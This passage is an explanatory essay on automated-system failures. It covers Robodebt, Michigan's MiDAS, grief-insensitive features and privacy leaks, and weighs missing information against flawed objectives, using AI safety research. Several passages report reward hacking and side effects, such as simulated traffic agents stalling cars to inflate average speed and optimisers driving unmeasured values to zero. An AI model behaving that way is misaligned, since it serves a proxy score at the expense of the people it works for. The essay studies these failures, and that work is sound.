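The remaining option is for the software to infer that someone is grieving. Another of Meyer's readers suggested rejecting any photo if at least 10% of its comments contained words like "sorry" or "condolences", and thought an intern could build the filter in a day. It might well have caught Rebecca's picture, but it would probably have missed the one Facebook chose for a third reader, which showed him with his wife and the man she later left him for. The photo was happy when he posted it, so its comments wouldn't have contained those words.

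Grieving people also want different things. One woman was startled and hurt to see pictures of her late father in her Year in Review, but she shared it because it reflected her year truthfully. Another, whose mother had died in February, was upset that her collection started in the spring and left the loss out. Detecting bereavement perfectly would not have shown which of them wanted the pictures.

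### What tact costs in privacy

To infer that someone is grieving, a system has to collect or keep evidence of their grief. In January 2014, Mike Seay of Illinois received a letter from the office-supply chain OfficeMax addressed to "Mike Seay, Daughter Killed in Car Crash". His daughter Ashley, 17, had died the year before. OfficeMax had rented the mailing list from another company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dad gets OfficeMax mail addressed ‘Daughter Killed in Car Crash’* (2014). Seay wanted to know why an office-supply company would need that information.

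Techdirt's *Open Letter To Data Brokers Are A Bunch Of Idiots* quotes OfficeMax as saying that it had not asked for personal details and had since improved its filters for inappropriate information. A better filter would have spared Seay the envelope, but the list company could still have kept the record of his daughter's death and rented it to others without his finding out.

Withholding information can reveal it too. *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026) examined the data that fertility apps send to advertising networks. The app What to Expect labels its ad requests with terms such as "pregnancy" or "baby". After a user reports a loss, the app leaves the label blank, possibly to protect her. But it rarely does so for any other reason, so the blank label reveals the loss. The app also sends a week number that apparently stops changing, which reveals roughly when the loss happened. The researchers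 think the leak was accidental.

A blank label can reveal a loss if few other users send one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of users have had a loss and always send a blank, while other users do so 0.1% of the time. About 91% of blanks would then come from users who have had a loss. If the app also left the label blank for a random 20% of other users, that share would fall to about 5%. The company would lose some advertising income, and it would also have to remove the week number.

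A company can avoid most of this by not targeting pregnant women at all. If it never records the pregnancy, it doesn't need to learn about the loss. Brockell allowed for this in her letter, asking companies to advertise to her accordingly or "maybe just maybe, not at all". The conflict between tact and privacy is therefore severe only for a company that insists on using intimate information to sell things. A photo library has a harder time avoiding the conflict, because people keep it for the memories it holds. Lauren Goode, a writer who had called off her wedding, didn't want to empty her albums to stop the reminders. She asked for "a chisel, not a sledgehammer", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Internet Does Not Let You Forget*.

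### Is a small error rate acceptable?

A company might reply that every popular product upsets somebody. Jonathan Gheller, who managed Year in Review, apologised to Meyer but also said that the feature "was awesome for a lot of people". This is a reasonable defence of having such a feature at all, because a ban on anything that might remind bereaved people of their loss would allow very little.

But some of these harms are more common than they sound. About one in four US pregnancies ends in loss, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail to support individuals grieving* (2021). Many losses happen early, so the share is probably lower among women advertisers have identified. Even so, software that assumes every pregnancy leads to a birth will often be wrong.

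The errors also hurt the same people repeatedly. Facebook and ThinkUp both presented Meyer's daughter's death to him as a success. BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* reports that Brockell received e-mails offering to track her dead child's credit, as well as the advertisements. If ten products each hurt the same 1% of users, one person in 100 is hurt ten times and the rest notice nothing, while each company sees only the harm from its own product.

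Facebook could also have kept Year in Review without hurting Meyer by asking users before showing them the picture. Suppose that 98 users in 100 would enjoy the picture and 2 would be distressed by it. If Facebook asks, the two decline, but 28 of the others also miss the picture because they don't bother to answer. Asking is better if the picture hurts each distressed user more than 14 times as much as it pleases a happy one. That seems likely for a parent whose child has just died, but less likely for someone who had a dull year. A company can easily count the 28 people it loses by asking, but it may never hear from the two it hurts by not asking.

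## What happens when benefit agencies act on partial records?

Asking people for missing information protects them only if the agency doesn't act against them when they don't answer. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services asked welfare recipients to explain differences between their income records, and it billed many of those who didn't reply for debts they didn't owe. Australians call the scheme Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. It found that the scheme's method of calculating income was inaccurate and unlawful.

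### A year's pay in equal slices

Australian benefit recipients report their income every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight falls once the income passes a threshold, as the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains. The tax office had only the yearly totals that employers sent it. Human Services compared these totals with what recipients had declared and found 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years.

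According to the commission's report, reprinted in part in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department then told the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain it or accepted the tax office's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review, a method called *income averaging*. If the average was too high for the benefit the recipient had received in a fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment.

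Suppose a warehouse worker earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, earning nothing. The employer reports $16,900 for the year, and the software averages this over 26 fortnights, to $650 each. Assume that recipients can earn $150 a fortnight without penalty and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
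|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | $1,300 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $650 | $650 |
| False debt per fortnight | None, as the worker claimed nothing | 0.5 × ($650 − $150) = $250 |

The false debt is 13 × $250, or $3,250, although the worker reported every dollar correctly. The department could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $3,575.

This debt would disappear if the software had the date the worker lost the job, because $16,900 spread over 13 fortnights gives the correct $1,300 a fortnight. But the dates employers supplied did not always match the time worked. Even correct dates would not help a casual worker who claimed benefits only in fortnights with few shifts. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't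 coincide.

Averaging can be reasonable when other evidence shows that a person's income was steady, since the yearly total doesn't show this. Before Robodebt, staff used averaging occasionally, usually with such evidence and the recipient's agreement. Robodebt averaged income without that evidence.

### Who had to find the payslips?

Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted the recipient, read the file and used their legal powers to get pay details from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the department's figure themselves, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier. Nobody had warned them at the time that they would need records of those earnings.

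Averaging was the normal procedure, although officials defended it as a last resort for people who had ignored a chance to give better information. The department had tested the process on 2,600 people in 2015, and about 60% did not respond. The commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60% of the department's planned reviews would probably lead to inaccurate debts.

Unanswered letters also made the scheme look more accurate than it was. The department reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Both readings overstated the scheme's accuracy, because the software could create a debt when someone didn't reply. If, for example, 60 people in 100 ignored the letter and averaging produced a debt for each of them, 60 of the 80 debts would have been created without a reply.

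The department sometimes already had the missing facts. A staff member told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had provided earlier. The same person described bugs that better fortnightly data would not have fixed, such as the software counting someone's income twice after misidentifying the employer.

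A false debt could quickly cost people money. The department deducted repayments from current recipients' benefits and ordered banks and the tax office to hand over former recipients' savings and tax refunds. Software generated the vast majority of these orders.

Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. One man, or someone acting for him, had told the benefits department in 2015 that he had anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, his file should have carried a warning that he was vulnerable, and the benefits department should have noticed that the warning was missing when it investigated after his death.

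### What the scheme cost

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the scheme "recovered" A$1.76 billion, but that figure probably includes money nobody paid, because it is so close to the commission's total for cancelled debts.

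Recipients had also brought a class action, which the government settled in 2020 on the day set for trial. The first settlement added $112 million in interest, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would not be taxed on their payments.

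SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That total must include the $1.751 billion in cancelled debts, so nearly three-quarters of the reported cost is money the government had no right to collect.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but it accused people of fraud as well as overpayment. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could decide fraud cases automatically. Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to operate without human oversight.

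One cause was averaging earnings over a quarter. Suppose a claimant earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. Averaged over 13 weeks, her earnings come to $600 a week, so she appears to have been paid during the seven weeks she was unemployed, and her truthful claim for those weeks looks dishonest.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from a review of only some of these cases, and other reviews covered different groups.

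| Cases examined | Reported | Findings that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings that people appealed | February 2016 | 92% |
| Some of the 53,633 flagged cases | December 2016 | 93% |
| 14,454 from a further group of 28,000 | May 2017 | 47.5% |

*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) attributes the 93% figure for appeals to the state auditor. That figure may be too high for cases in general, because people with a good defence are more likely to appeal. But the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations in 2014, so some with a good defence missed the deadline. Given the May 2017 figure, it would be wrong to apply 93% to every case.

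Quarterly averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 group, or about 4,900 cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do. Missing wage records therefore no longer counted against the claimant, though some of the people cleared may have cheated.

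The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state was still paying for the errors in autumn 2022.

### Whose ignorance was it?

Two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse in these cases. *Machine ignorance* is context ignorance in the software. *Institutional ignorance* means the people who can change or stop the software don't know the missing facts either. Robodebt's software lacked every fact in the table below, but someone in government had each one or could have obtained it.

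| Fact missing from the software | What officials had |
|---|---|
| What a person earned each fortnight | Evidence in some old files, and legal power to ask employers |
| Averaging usually gives the wrong debt | A 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones |
| Averaging may be unlawful | Legal advice from 2014 |
| Most recipients may not reply | The results of the 2015 pilot |

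The legal advice came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. In January 2015 its officials repeated that the plan would require a change in the law. Human Services then removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from its draft brief to the minister. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

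Some of those involved really did not know that the idea was unlawful. The two Human Services officials who developed it in 2014 were not lawyers, and the commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage. They thought the department had always used averaging. Cabinet members who relied on the March proposal did not know either, but only because officials had left that fact out.

Other officials cannot easily plead ignorance. The minister, Scott Morrison, had signed a brief in February 2015 stating that the plan needed new legislation. The commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the later proposal contradicted the brief. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concluded that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman,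 who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four other people, and it did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

An institution can also remain ignorant of a problem partly because members who know about it keep the news from spreading. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it. The commission found that when an acting head asked for legal advice on averaging in January 2017, his superior had the work halted because she feared that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

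The scheme's purpose was to save money, and the commission concluded that the government could not reach its promised savings without averaging earnings. Accurate earnings data would have undermined that purpose, so better information would have changed little, just as it would for a feed ranker that gives no weight to users' regret.

The use of averaging may not have depended on the software. Staff ran the process by hand for a year before the online system opened in July 2016, and their use of averaging had already grown sharply by then. In 2017 the department put a manual step back before each averaged calculation, yet averaging continued until 2019. Human approval added little when the person approving had the same yearly total and rule as the software.

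Automation still mattered because of its scale. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year. At that rate, 866,857 cases would have taken them more than 40 years, and some would probably have noticed the errors well before they finished. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, did notice the errors and raised her concerns with supervisors in early 2016. She e-mailed the head of the department a year later, but got no serious answer.

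A government can reasonably use yearly totals to choose which files to examine. The harm came from also using those totals to decide whether people owed money. If the department had created debts only when it had evidence of fortnightly earnings, it would have missed some real overpayments, but the gaps in the software's data would have done recipients very little harm.

Going by the dates alone, Michigan's officials have a better claim to ignorance, because the agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions six months before the auditor reported the 92% figure. That doesn't excuse letting a program accuse people of fraud before anyone had checked its accuracy.

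The Royal Commission recommended attaching any legal advice on the need for new legislation to budget proposals that go to ministers. This would have informed the rest of Cabinet, but it might not have stopped a minister who had already received the warning. The commission also recommended making the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, which would have let Whiteford check the rule instead of guessing. He had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

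## Is ignorance of context a separate cause of failure?

Robodebt's software lacked people's fortnightly earnings, but the government was also counting on savings that accurate earnings data would not have produced. Either the missing information or the purpose of the scheme could therefore explain the false debts. Many of the other failures can similarly be explained by missing information or by the system's purpose.

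In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined an automatic bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory had the wrong target, since the owner wanted profit, and it had no sales figures. Fixing only one of these faults would not have been enough, because a factory set to maximize output would ignore sales figures, and one set to maximize profit would need them to determine when to stop.

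A failure like this has at least four possible explanations: the system lacked a fact, it had the wrong objective, its engineers left out a known safeguard, or the organisation around it was bound to have an accident eventually.

### No objective can use a fact the system can't detect

The argument for treating ignorance as a separate cause starts from the fact that a controller can't respond reliably to situations it can't tell apart, as Ashby's dial illustrated. If those situations call for different actions, the controller will sometimes choose the wrong one, however good its objective is.

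Suppose a hospital pump gives a painkiller to 1,000 patients, one of whom has an allergy that nobody recorded. The pump's objective correctly weighs relief against harm, and its code has no faults. The pump could reliably spare the allergic patient only by withholding the drug from everyone, which would leave the other 999 in pain. If it gives everyone the drug and the allergic patient has a severe reaction, the missing allergy record is the only fault to correct.

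*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) allows for ignorance of context as a separate cause in its classification of machine-learning accidents. One category, listed separately from systems with a wrong objective, covers systems that have the correct objective and would behave well with perfect beliefs, but decide badly because they learned from poor data or because their model is too simple for the situation.

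Economists reached a similar conclusion about people. They call someone who delegates a decision the *principal* and the person who makes it the *agent*. Missing information can be enough to make an agent choose something the principal would not want. For example, a manager who wants exactly what the owner wants might lend to a customer without knowing that the customer is bankrupt. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), conflicting incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for an agent to act against the principal's wishes.

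Wiener argued that people who supervise a machine may have the power to stop it but still fail to, because they lack the information to know when they should. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

### Would a better objective make the system hold back?

A critic can accept all this and still blame the objective, because a system that can't tell two situations apart doesn't have to act in either of them. If its objective penalized mistakes heavily enough, it would wait, ask someone or leave things alone. On this view, ignorance explains why a system does less good than it might, but if the system does harm, its objective was wrong.

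Amodei and colleagues give an example that supports the critic. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, even if its model of the vase is perfectly accurate. An objective that covers only one part of the environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot will cause a lot of damage for a tiny gain on its task.

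Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot's objective covers only some of those attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could still lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

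One of their examples is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The table uses invented starting figures and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero. The system maximises only revenue and engagement quality.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
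|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first because the feed earned very little at the start. It then falls below its original level while the system's score keeps improving. Someone who tested the system only for the first few weeks could conclude that its objective was fine.

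Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either unattainable or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The result doesn't depend on how much the robot knows. A robot with perfect information about community well-being would still reduce it, because its objective gives it no reason to do otherwise.

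In the model, the harm disappears if the robot keeps every attribute omitted from its objective at its starting value. But a robot can do this reliably only if it can detect its effects on those attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown. This correction to the objective therefore requires some of the missing information.

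Other researchers have tried to make systems cautious without listing what they should protect. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that pursues its own goal while preserving its ability to achieve other, randomly chosen goals. Breaking a vase would make some of those goals impossible, so the agent has a reason to go around it. In tests, these agents avoided side effects even though nobody had specified what counted as one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead describes a way to reduce how much a system learns from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

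Amodei and colleagues suggest making the agent uncertain about its objective and having it assume at the start that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. This is sensible where things are already fairly good, as in a tidy office. But a system still needs some knowledge to be cautious in the right places. The pump, for example, would hold back only if it had an estimate of how common unrecorded allergies are.

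Doing nothing can also be harmful. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop, and Spain's solar plants worsened the 2025 blackout by disconnecting. A system that takes no chances may also be useless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that might, in the worst case, make a tiny gain by destroying a huge amount of something its objective omits. The only way to rule this out is to switch the robot off immediately, which also prevents it from doing any good.

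The pump is a counterexample to the critic's strongest claim, that harm always shows a wrong objective. If one patient in 1,000 has an unrecorded allergy, a good objective would probably still favour giving the drug. But the critic is right about many real systems, because their objectives gave no weight to the harm the systems caused.

### Were known safeguards missing?

An engineer might think this dispute misses the point. Every complicated system lacks some facts and has a slightly wrong objective, so competent designers expect mistakes and add safeguards. If a well-known safeguard was missing or unused, the engineering was at fault.

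*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares some of the categories from 2016 with real accidents. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, but missing knowledge seems to be only part of the explanation. Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads and had put a human operator in the car because it expected the system to fail sometimes. The operator was distracted by a phone.

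According to Raji and Dobbe, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. The board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's software failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The NTSB criticised how the system checked that the driver was paying attention.

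This explanation fits Knight Capital well, since the law already required the kind of limit that the firm lacked. It also fits the 737 MAX, which had a second sensor that MCAS could have used.

But a missing safeguard explains why harm continued, and does little to explain why the system acted wrongly in the first place. A working position limit would have stopped Knight's router whether it had lost count of its orders, had the wrong objective or had been hacked. If the missing limit is the real cause, then failures blamed on wrong objectives or faulty code are also just poor engineering, and the explanation no longer distinguishes one failure from another.

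Sometimes no standard safeguard can supply the facts a system lacks. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a system, built on IBM's Watson, to advise on cancer treatment. Health privacy laws denied it access to patients' records, so it drew on official guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe report that its advice was often too general to be useful, and that the project ended before any physician trusted it enough to use it on actual patients. The hospital avoided harm by not relying on the tool, but better engineering alone could not have given it legal access to the records.

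### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed accidents to the system as a whole. He developed *normal accident theory* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes the two properties that make a system vulnerable: *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and *tight coupling*, which means that trouble spreads before people can contain it.

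If a system has both properties, a few small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats its safeguards. Perrow calls such an accident normal because it follows from the nature of the system, even though it may be very rare.

Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and operators could easily have handled each one alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could mislead the operators. The operators made things worse by following their training, and more than half of the core melted.

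Perrow lists "indirect information" and "limited understanding" among the marks of a complex system, so he agrees that ignorance matters. But giving one controller the fact it lacked may prevent only a repeat of the last accident, because the next one will come from a different combination of failures. Perrow also cites Scott Sagan's argument that backup equipment may do more harm than good. Amazon's outage, which began when two copies of the Enactor interfered with each other, is some evidence for this.

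The Flash Crash is probably the best example, among the financial and industrial cases, of ignorance of context as a separate cause of failure. Many firms stopped trading for sensible reasons, and no single firm had the information or the power to prevent the combined effect.

Most of the other cases fit Perrow's theory badly by his own standard, which is that nobody has done anything seriously wrong in a typical system accident. He excludes the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. The same standard excludes Knight's untested code, Boeing's use of a single sensor and the advice that Australian officials withheld from Cabinet. Perrow considers such preventable failures much more common than true system accidents, which concedes a lot to the engineering explanation.

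His theory is also compatible with the other three. It predicts that some combination of faults will eventually cause an accident, but the system's owner must still decide afterwards whether to change the data, the objective or the code.

### Dividing the loss

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see why people disagree about information and objectives. Let value mean how good a result is for the people the system should serve, and define four quantities:

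- A is the best value that a system with full information could achieve.
- B is the best value it could achieve with the information it actually has.
- C is the value of the policy that its given objective selects on that information.
- D is the value of what its code actually does.

The total loss, A − D, then splits into three parts:

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

A − B is the loss from missing information, B − C is the loss from a wrong objective, and C − D is the loss from bugs. This appears to give each cause a separate share of the loss.

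Suppose a platform's filter finds 100 graphic videos that it can't tell apart. Ninety are propaganda, and removing each is worth +1. The other ten are evidence of war crimes, and removing each is worth −5. The filter's objective rewards every removal equally, and its code works properly, so it removes all 100, for a total value of 90 − 50 = 40.

With full information, a filter with the right objective would remove only the propaganda, for a value of 90. With the information it has, its best option is to remove everything. So A is 90, while B, C and D are all 40, and the formula attributes the whole loss of 50 to missing information.

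That result depends on which correction comes first. Suppose the platform first labels every video correctly but keeps the old objective. The filter still removes everything, because the objective rewards every removal, and the value stays at 40. Correcting the objective then raises the value to 90, so the whole gain seems to come from that correction.

| Pieces of evidence among the 100 videos | No repair | Information only | Objective only | Both |
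|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| 20 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 80 |

Neither order is more correct. The loss depends on information and the objective together, so it can't be attributed to just one of them. Averaging the two orders is only a convention for dividing the blame, and would assign 25 points to each.

The second row gives more support to the critic who blames the objective. With 20 pieces of evidence, removing everything is worth 80 − 100 = −20. A filter with the right objective would leave all the videos up, for a value of 0, although it still couldn't tell them apart. Leaving everything up is better than removing everything when there are at least 17 pieces of evidence. In those cases, the right objective alone prevents all of the net harm, and missing information explains only the further 80 points that the filter could have gained.

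But the filter holds back only if its estimate of how many videos are evidence is roughly accurate. If it had the right objective but estimated 10 when there were really 20, it would remove everything and lose 20 points. The formula would count this loss under B − C, as if the objective were wrong, although the mistake was in the estimate. The share that the formula assigns to the objective can therefore include some losses caused by ignorance.

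Order doesn't matter when the objective is already right. If the filter in the first row had valued evidence correctly from the start, it would still remove everything, because 40 is better than 0, and better information alone would raise the value to 90. No fault in the objective would explain any of the failure. Ignorance can therefore be a separate cause of failure, though the example doesn't show how often real systems have objectives good enough for this to happen.

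### When more information does harm

If a system has the right objective, more information can't lower the best value it can achieve, because it can ignore the information and follow any policy it could have followed before.

This guarantee applies only to the best policy, and a real system may misunderstand a new fact or respond badly to it. It also holds only if collecting the information has no drawbacks and other people don't change their behaviour because the system has it. If a system collects data about people's grief, for instance, the loss of privacy may outweigh the gain in tact.

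A system with a wrong objective has no such guarantee, because it chooses the policy that scores best by its own measure. Suppose a government complains about every video that documents its crimes. The platform's filter gains one point for removing a video that drew a complaint and loses one point for any other removal. If the filter can't tell the 100 videos apart, removing them all would score 10 − 90 = −80, so it removes none and does no harm. If it then learns which ten are evidence, it removes exactly those, which scores 10 but has a true value of −50.

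Economists have found the same effect between people. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between options for a principal with different tastes. Without information, the agent takes the option the principal prefers, which is worth about 0.71 to her. With full information, the agent chooses an outcome that it likes and she dislikes, and her payoff falls to zero.

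Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, examined this question using a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas. A learning program decided each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the rules on social distancing. Its objective counted infections and the severity of the rules but omitted the political cost, which the true objective included. More random testing gave the program a more accurate picture of the epidemic, but it scored about the same on its own objective and slightly worse on the true one.

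Greater capability had clearer effects. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues changed the goal from short journeys to high average speed. Small models learned to merge cars onto a highway by slowing the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left their passengers stuck.

This evidence has limits. The harm from better testing was small and appeared in one simulation. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed objectives across four environments, and only five of those objectives led to a drop in true value. In one video game, for example, more capable programs did better on both the flawed objective and the true one. More information may therefore help even with some imperfect objectives.

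Still, an owner should check what a system will do with a fact before supplying it. Broad knowledge suits Drexler's translation program because it helps the program translate. Depending on its objective, an advertising program that learns of a woman's pregnancy loss may stop showing her baby advertisements, or it may sell her something else while she is grieving.

### Which repair would have worked?

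Since blame can depend on the order of repairs, it is more useful to ask what each repair would have achieved by itself. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give investigators similar advice in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They distinguish errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and trace these to the agent's design and circumstances. They accept that some of their categories overlap, and recommend placing a factor where it best helps identify a repair.

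A simple *repair test* is to consider whether changing only one thing would have prevented most of the harm. The change can be giving the system the missing fact, correcting its objective or rule, or making its code do what its design required. Spending caps and off switches are excluded because they can limit harm from any of the three causes.

In the table, "partly" means a repair would have prevented some of the harm, and a question mark means the evidence doesn't support a confident answer.

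| System | Supply the missing fact | Correct the objective or rule | Fix the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling algorithm in the Flash Crash | No | Partly? | No |
| Knight Capital's router | Yes | No | Yes (same repair) |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Spanish solar plants | No | No? | No |
| Amazon's Enactor | Yes | No | Yes (same repair) |
| Engagement-based rankers | No | Partly? | No |
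| YouTube's filter and the Syrian footage | Partly? | Partly? | No |
| Google's filter and the medical photographs | Yes | No? | No |
| Facebook's Year in Review | No | Yes? | No |
| Microsoft's poll about a death | No | Yes | No |
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | No |

Google's filter is the clearest case of ignorance as a separate cause of failure. It could not detect that a nurse had requested the father's photos, and because child abuse is so harmful, even a filter with a good objective would probably have flagged them for review. Ignorance explains only the flag, though, not Google's later refusal to restore the father's account.

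MCAS also acted on bad information, but a better rule might have been enough to stop it. A rule that treated the pilots' repeated corrections as a sign of a false reading could have switched MCAS off.

Microsoft's polling software already had the relevant facts about Lilie James's death, so more information would not have helped. For Year in Review, a program that selects the most popular photo would also have chosen Rebecca Meyer's picture even with a record of her death. If the objective had been to show people photos they would be glad to see, asking them first would have served it. A good objective can sometimes make up for missing information by leading a system to collect it.

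The distinction between information and objective is hard to apply to the selling algorithm and the solar plants because they followed fixed rules. A rule that sets sales at 9% of volume can't use prices, so engineers who want the algorithm to respond to prices have to both supply them and change the rule. Likewise, a solar plant whose reactive power depends only on its output would need both another measurement and a new rule to respond to anything else. It therefore makes little sense to divide the blame between the missing information and the objective. The table has "partly" for the selling algorithm because a rule that gave more weight to the cost of selling too fast might have led to a slower pace even without prices.

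Rankers learn from data but have a similar problem, since a prediction of readers' regret does not affect the ranking if the formula gives it no weight. Changing the ranking can reduce some of the harm, as Facebook's emergency measures did.

YouTube's filter resembles the invented one, except that the company could have protected only some of the evidence by getting the missing information available to it. A more cautious objective would have protected more of the evidence but also left more propaganda online.

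Either repair alone would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts. With accurate fortnightly earnings, the software would have produced correct bills under the existing benefit rules. An objective that gave proper weight to false debts would have stopped it from billing people based on averages alone. How much blame each fault receives again depends on which is repaired first. The first repair to Robodebt would appear to solve the whole problem, whereas the first repair in the case of the videos appears to achieve nothing.

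At Knight and Amazon, supplying the missing fact and fixing the bug were the same repair. The missing fact alone would have prevented most of the harm in only three of the other nine cases: MCAS, Google's filter and Robodebt. In two of those three, a better objective or rule would or might have done the same. Ignorance contributed to most of the failures in the table, but it was rarely the only thing that needed fixing.

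These eleven cases are not a fair sample of automated systems. People investigated them because something had gone badly wrong, and failures are easier to report when someone can name the fact that would have prevented them. Nobody has counted the filters and routers that lacked the same facts and did no harm. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigators, who blame whatever conditions they find at the damaged plant and don't check how many plants with the same conditions had no accident.

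## Can limits on authority make up for missing knowledge?

The repair test leaves out spending caps and off switches, but they appeal to an owner who wants to survive the next failure. A *hard limit* stops or caps a system's actions at a preset threshold, whatever the cause, so it takes effect before anyone knows what went wrong.

### What a hard limit guarantees

Suppose a limit triggers when losses reach L, losses can grow no faster than r per minute, and the system takes d minutes to stop completely. Then

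total loss ≤ L + r × d.

If a program can lose $3 million a minute and is stopped 20 seconds after its losses reach a $1 million limit, it loses at most $2 million. Its owner can reduce that maximum by lowering the limit, slowing the program or shortening the delay.

The owner still needs some reliable information. The limit has to be based on a measurement of the loss, or of something closely tied to it, and it has to trigger a stop that works. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit but had not connected it to its router. Stopping the system also has to end the loss, but a broker that stops trading still owns shares that may keep falling in value.

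| Limit | What it must measure | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position cap | The total held or owed | Many small losses that leave little on the books |
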